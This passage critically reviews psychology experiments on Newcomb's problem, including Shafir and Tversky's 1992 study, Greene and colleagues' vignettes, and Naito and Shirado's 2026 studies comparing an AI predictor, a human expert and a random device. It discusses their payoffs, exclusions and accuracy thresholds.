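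Still, participants could have had that much doubt without believing in anything supernatural, simply by suspecting a trick. Slezak discusses a similar argument by the philosopher McKay, who wrote in 2004 that a sufficiently reliable predictor "undermines your belief that your choice can have no causal influence" and might make you suspect clever cheating. Slezak objects that McKay is changing the problem, which rules out such influence. This is a fair objection to a philosopher trying to solve the puzzle, but participants in a psychology experiment don't have to believe what the experimenter tells them. These participants would have been right to be suspicious, because the program and its record were both made up. Asking them to announce their choice before pressing the key ruled out one way of cheating, but it may also have made them think of cheating.

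Another doubt, suggested by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, is that participants may have thought the program detected only their initial inclination. Someone who had already noticed that inclination would then learn nothing more about Box B from their final decision, so even an evidential decision theorist could take both boxes. Neal agrees that this would not be a genuine Newcomb problem, but sees little reason to think participants understood the program this way.

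Shafir and Tversky could have narrowed these possibilities by asking participants whether they thought their choice could affect the contents, how far they trusted the program's record and the reasons for their choice. Without those answers, the 65 percent who took one box give at most an upper limit on the share of quasi-magical thinkers. The experiment also had no version without a predictor, which would have shown how many people leave 20 points behind out of caution, indifference or dislike of greed. Later researchers used a random device for this purpose, and others, who took more care to rule out backward causation, found that most participants took both boxes.

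### Whether one-boxing is a mistake

Whether the evidential one-boxers among the participants were making a mistake depends on which decision theory is right, so even complete information about participants' beliefs would not settle it. The causal decision theorists Allan Gibbard and William Harper say that the predictor rewards irrationality. Slezak replies that if "irrationality" reliably pays this well, it must be rational. But he doesn't side with the one-boxers. He thinks the predictor only reflects your own decision back at you, so to decide, you have to take account of a decision you have not yet made. He concludes that the problem is incoherent, like a drawing of an impossible staircase, and that neither answer is a failure of rationality.

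Tversky had already worked on a more practical approach to such disputes. In 1974 he and Paul Slovic suggested that people should become more willing to accept a sound principle of choice as they understand it better. They tested this with a principle closely related to the sure-thing principle, showing participants one argument for it and one against it. Participants found the argument against it at least as convincing, and they did not tend to change their choices to fit the principle.

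The 1992 experiment did not test whether the 26 one-boxers in Newcomb's problem would switch after reading the dominance argument alongside the expected-value argument. If most had switched, it would be more plausible that they had overlooked something, whereas if they had kept their answer, it would be harder to blame a failure to think the problem through. Most of the Scientific American correspondents who picked a side one-boxed after reading both arguments, but they were volunteers, and nobody knows what they would have chosen beforehand.

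## Experiments that change the description or the predictor

Shafir and Tversky thought that one-boxers had not worked out the payoff of each choice in each situation. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* (2024) reports two experiments relevant to this idea. In the first, participants had to work out two of the four possible payoffs before choosing, and most one-boxed. In the second, Greene and colleagues asked four payoff questions, and most participants two-boxed.

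Both experiments used a vignette (a short written scenario) without boxes and asked participants what they would do. In it, you are on a game show, and the host offers you $1,000. Before the show, a machine predicted whether you would take the money. If it predicted that you would refuse, $1 million is already in your bank account, but you haven't been able to check. The machine has made two million predictions and has never been wrong. Refusing the $1,000 is one-boxing, and taking it is two-boxing. The prizes were imaginary. The participants all lived in the United States and were paid $1 or $1.50 to take part.

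| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| How the machine predicts | No explanation | It collected information about you before the show |
| Comprehension questions about the payoffs | Two | Four |
| Recruitment platform | Amazon Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
| People recruited | 343 | 320 |
| People kept in the analysis | 99 | 92 |
| One-boxed | 84 (84.8%) | 31 (33.7%) |
| Two-boxed | 15 (15.2%) | 61 (66.3%) |

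Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 51 percentage points between groups of this size. But the two versions of the experiment differed in all of the first three rows of the table, so any of those differences could have caused the gap, alone or in combination. Testing every combination would take eight versions, and Greene and colleagues ran two. Even one more would have helped, such as giving the original vignette to people from Prolific with all four questions.

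### What the extra questions may have done

The new sentence about collecting information was meant to rule out backward causation by giving the machine an ordinary way to make its forecast. The abstract of *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* emphasizes this change, but in the discussion Greene and colleagues say the comprehension questions probably mattered more. Shafir and Tversky had also given participants an ordinary explanation of the predictor in their 1992 experiment, and 65 percent still one-boxed. This comparison is suggestive at best, because that experiment also had different prizes and participants.

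The two questions in the first experiment were about what you would receive if the machine correctly predicted that you would refuse, and if it correctly predicted that you would take the money. Someone who has just answered them has a choice between a million and a thousand in mind. The second experiment added questions about wrong predictions. These make it easier to see that the million is either in the account or not, whatever you do now, which is the starting point of the dominance argument. (The manuscript prints one of the wrong-prediction questions twice and leaves out the question about correctly predicted taking, presumably by mistake.)

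Greene and colleagues suspect that people use an unspoken rule of thumb that if two things almost always go together, one probably causes the other. When people think about wrong predictions, the rule no longer applies, so they take the thousand. Greene and colleagues present this as an alternative to quasi-magical thinking, but the two are hard to tell apart, since neither requires people to believe that their choice affects the money. The rule of thumb mainly adds a reason why people would act as if their choice did affect it.

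Four questions may not be more neutral than two. The machine had made two million correct predictions and no errors, so participants had little reason to spend half their time thinking about its errors, and some may have wondered why the researchers kept mentioning them. If they concluded that the machine was less reliable than the vignette claimed, they had a reason unrelated to causation to take the money. Greene and colleagues did not ask participants how accurate they thought the machine was.

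### The people left out

The results of each experiment exclude about 71 percent of the recruits. Recruits were counted only if they followed the instructions, passed attention checks and answered every comprehension question correctly, including four about a separate vignette on taking a pill. Some of those excluded may have understood Newcomb's problem but made a mistake about the pill. Greene and colleagues don't report how many people failed each test.

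Excluding people who misunderstand the payoffs is reasonable, since they are answering a different problem. But the percentages then describe a careful minority of the recruits. In the second experiment, the full group would have split evenly if 57 percent of the people excluded would have one-boxed. In the first, an even split would have required 64 percent of those excluded to two-box.

The exclusions could also have contributed to the gap between the experiments. Someone in the second experiment who was so impressed by the machine that they thought refusing the thousand always brings a million would probably have one-boxed. They would also probably have been excluded for wrongly answering the question about what happens when someone refuses and the machine has predicted wrongly. The first experiment had no such question, so a similar person could have stayed in the sample. The extra questions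 could therefore have raised the share of two-boxers without changing anyone's choice. Comparing the choices of everyone who answered, before any exclusions, would show how much this mattered.

### What two-boxers hoped to learn

Greene and colleagues also tested an explanation of two-boxing from causal decision theory. Joyce distinguishes how good an act is as news from how much good it does. Learning that you had refused the thousand would be excellent news, because you would almost certainly be a millionaire. A causal decision theorist can hope for that news and still take the thousand, since refusing it would not put the million in the account. If ordinary two-boxers take both boxes because they understand this distinction, they should prefer to learn that they had one-boxed.

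After choosing, participants imagined waking up after a night out, briefly unable to remember their decision. They then said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. In the first experiment, nine of the 15 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had two-boxed. In the second, 56 of the 61 two-boxers (92 percent) did. One-boxers also overwhelmingly hoped to learn that they had one-boxed.

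This counts against the idea that most of these two-boxers had reasoned their way to Joyce's position. They may have ignored or disbelieved the machine's record, in which case learning that they had taken the thousand would be the better news. Some may also have thought the question asked which decision they stood by. It came soon after they had chosen, and they could not answer that they had no preference. Asking how much money they would expect in the account if they learned they had made each choice would have distinguished these possibilities.

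The results didn't support a second explanation either. Many people care less about past pains and pleasures than about future ones, and Greene and colleagues wondered whether this bias was more common among two-boxers, who disregard the prediction because it has already been made. In the second experiment, 38 percent of two-boxers and 42 percent of one-boxers showed the bias in the pill vignette, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

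### Comparing an AI with a random device

Both experiments used imaginary money. *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) used real money and varied the predictor. It reports four studies with 1,305 people from Prolific, all with plans registered before data collection. In the three studies with boxes, Box A always held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants read that an AI system had already predicted their choice, that Box B contained $3 only if the AI had predicted one-boxing, and that nothing could now change the contents.

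No AI actually made predictions. In Study 1 the program always forecast one-boxing, so participants playing against the AI received $4 if they two-boxed and $3 if they one-boxed. Naito and Shirado also didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was, because they wanted to see how far people would trust it without knowing. Participants therefore had to guess whether the expected-value argument applied. They did not face Newcomb's problem as Neal defines it, because he requires them to know the predictor's accuracy and have good evidence for it.

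The most useful addition was a comparison group for whom a random device determined what was in Box B. These participants had the same possible payoffs, but no reason to think that the device used any information about them.

| Study | Random device or no prediction | AI | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, real money | 26.0% | 41.0% | – |
| Study 2, real money, no interaction | 15.3% | 45.0% | – |
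| Study 2, real money, with interaction | 15.3% | 42.0% | – |
| Study 3, vignettes | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

*Share of participants who one-boxed, or made the corresponding choice in a vignette*

In Study 1, with 100 people in each group, the AI appeared as a robot whose eyes followed the participant's cursor, and the random device was a picker wheel. Study 2 had 601 participants, some of whom first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Naito and Shirado had instructed the chatbot to make people feel "Understood" and "Predicted". It asked about their last expensive purchase and their attitude to luck, and finished by claiming to know what they would do next. The conversation made no detectable difference, and the label "AI" alone tripled the share of one-boxers.

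A raw one-boxing rate can be misleading. Even when a wheel or random generator decided what was in Box B, between 15 and 26 percent of people who had passed a comprehension check gave up a sure dollar by one-boxing. They may have been confused, careless or uneasy about taking everything. If the same share of people would one-box for such reasons when facing an AI, they would make up about a third of the AI group's one-boxers in Study 2 and more than half in Study 1. There is no way to make the same estimate for Shafir and Tversky's 65 percent.

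Naito and Shirado combine the two studies and find that the AI multiplied the odds of one-boxing (the number of one-boxers divided by the number of two-boxers) by 3.39. The figure is about 2.0 for Study 1 and 4.3 for Study 2, so the combined figure doesn't describe either study very well. The effect is clear, but its size seems to depend on details of the setup, including how many people one-box against the random device.

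They also calculate that one-boxing reduced participants' earnings by between 10.7 and 42.9 percent, compared with everyone taking both boxes. The lower figure assumes the AI always forecasts one-boxing, so a one-boxer loses $1 out of a possible $4. The higher figure assumes it always forecasts two-boxing, so a one-boxer loses the only dollar available. These estimates are fair if the forecast doesn't depend on the participant. But if a predictor were right 90 percent of the time, one-boxers would average $2.70 and two-boxers $1.30.

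### Whether participants trusted the AI enough

With prizes this close together, the expected-value argument needs a much better predictor than it does in the usual problem. If p is the probability that the forecast is correct whichever choice you make, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when:

3p > 1 + 3(1 − p)

6p > 4

p > 2/3

With the usual prizes, one-boxing has the higher evidential expected value if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005. In Naito and Shirado's Study 2, after choosing but before seeing the result, participants estimated how often the AI would predict their choice correctly if they played 100 times, starting fresh each time. The average estimate was 62.1 percent without the chatbot and 62.9 percent with it, compared with about 50 percent for the random generator.

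Naito and Shirado give a general formula for the threshold but don't compare it with these averages, both of which are below the threshold of two-thirds. At 62 percent, one-boxing has an expected value of $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14, so someone with that average belief who followed the expected-value argument would have taken both boxes.

However, an average can hide large differences between participants. If 45 percent of them thought the AI was right 80 percent of the time and the rest thought it was right 48 percent of the time, the average would be about 62 percent, and the first group would have a good expected-value reason to one-box. One-boxers would then report much more faith in the AI than two-boxers. But Naito and Shirado found no statistically significant difference between them (p, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance, was 0.634 with the chatbot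 and 0.080 without it). The second result is compatible with a modest difference, but hardly with one as large as in this example.

The expected-value argument also depends on the AI's accuracy for both choices, but participants estimated it only for the choice they had made. With these prizes, the two accuracies must total more than 133 percent for one-boxing to have the higher expected payoff. A one-boxer who answered 62 percent could therefore have had a good reason to one-box, if they thought the AI would correctly predict two-boxing more than 71 percent of the time. A two-boxer might answer 80 percent because they expected the AI to predict two-boxing for nearly everybody. So one-boxers and two-boxers could give similar estimates while holding different views of the AI.

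Ninan's point that people may give slight credence to their choice really influencing the box's contents is also less likely to explain the results here. Some participants may have suspected that the software would fill the box after they clicked, but with these prizes, they would have needed a credence above one in three for that suspicion to explain their choice.

### Naito and Shirado's explanation

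Since beliefs about accuracy did not distinguish one-boxers from two-boxers, Naito and Shirado propose a second factor, which they call internal coherence. People anticipate what they will do, assume that the AI has predicted this, and treat their final choice as carrying out what they anticipated. The choice and the prediction then seem linked, so people see themselves as choosing between $3 and $1. Naito and Shirado call this "predictive binding" and don't regard it as irrational.

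Naito and Shirado tested the idea by fitting four mathematical models to the choices in Study 2. In the best-fitting model, people sometimes treat their choice as linked to the prediction and sometimes as independent of it, and the mix depends on whether they face an AI or a random device. This model fitted only slightly better than one in which everyone always assumes the link. The estimated chance of assuming the link was 68 percent with the AI and 44 percent with the random device, but the uncertainty was large. The model gave an 83 percent probability that the AI increased this chance, which they acknowledge is below the usual 95 percent standard.

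The larger problem is that they inferred internal coherence from the choices it is supposed to explain. They could have tested for it independently by asking participants, for example, whether they thought the AI would have predicted differently if they had been about to choose differently.

Their questionnaires make some other explanations less likely. Views on free will and determinism did not predict choice, although several of Gardner's correspondents thought the whole puzzle depended on free will. Liking or disliking AI did not predict choice either. People with higher scores for AI literacy were more likely to one-box, so ignorance about AI is an unlikely explanation for one-boxing. Risk-takers were also more likely to one-box, which makes sense because taking Box B alone could leave them with nothing. These were exploratory comparisons across many traits, so some results could be due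 to chance.

### Human experts and repeated predictions

Study 3 shows that the effect isn't specific to AI. Each of 303 participants read three vignettes, one with an AI predictor, one with a human expert and one with no prediction. In one vignette, a phone company has already given a discounted plan to customers it expects to use little data. You don't know whether you are one of them, and the company offers you a free coupon for extra data. Declining the coupon corresponds to one-boxing. Across the three vignettes, people gave up the sure benefit, such as the coupon, more often when a human expert had made the prediction than when an AI had.

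Real-life settings also give people ordinary reasons for restraint. The phone company has settled who gets the discount this year, but a customer might decline the coupon to look like a light user next year. A freelancer in another vignette might avoid applying for too many tasks because the platform will probably assess them again. Neal's definition excludes such motives by requiring that only the money from a single round matters. Naito and Shirado's vignettes describe the current decision as final but don't rule out later ones.

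The same problem affects Study 4, in which 201 people played for money five times and saw the AI's prediction after each round. For about half of them, the AI always predicted one-boxing, and the share of one-boxers stayed roughly the same. For the others, it always predicted two-boxing, and the share of one-boxers fell from 51.5 percent in the first round to about 31 percent in the last, because participants stopped giving up a dollar to take only an empty box. The AI therefore seemed to become more accurate, from 48.5 to 69.3 percent, although its prediction never changed.

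Naito and Shirado emphasize that 31 percent is still twice the rate with the random generator in Study 2. They take this as evidence that people keep treating the AI as an authority even after it has repeatedly been wrong about them. But nobody had told participants that the AI would never change its forecast. Someone who one-boxed in the early rounds may have been trying to teach it to expect one-boxing, which would make sense even for a committed two-boxer if the AI could learn. That motive should disappear in the last round if participants knew it was the last and had kept track. A version in which participants knew that the AI made all five forecasts before the first round would remove the motive altogether.

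### Towards a real predictor

None of these experiments had a predictor that worked. Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015) came closer in *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*. They recorded how participants moved a computer mouse while reading the explanation of the problem and while deciding, and used the movements to predict choices before participants made them, with 73 percent accuracy. If the accuracy were the same for both choices, it would be high enough for the expected-value argument for taking one box, even with Naito and Shirado's prizes.

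Tabatabaeian and colleagues' one-page abstract doesn't report how many people took part or how many made each choice. If 73 percent of them made the same choice, predicting that choice for everyone would have been as accurate as the study's predictions.

A predictor also has to fill the box before people do their final thinking, or their deliberation could influence the forecast. Slezak suggests that a predictor could use brain signals from less than half a second before people become aware of their decision, which Neal calls "ridiculous" because it leaves no time to reconsider. Of the mouse movements, only those during the explanation come early enough. If these alone predicted both choices well, researchers could fill the box honestly and tell later participants how often the program had been right about one-boxers and about two-boxers.
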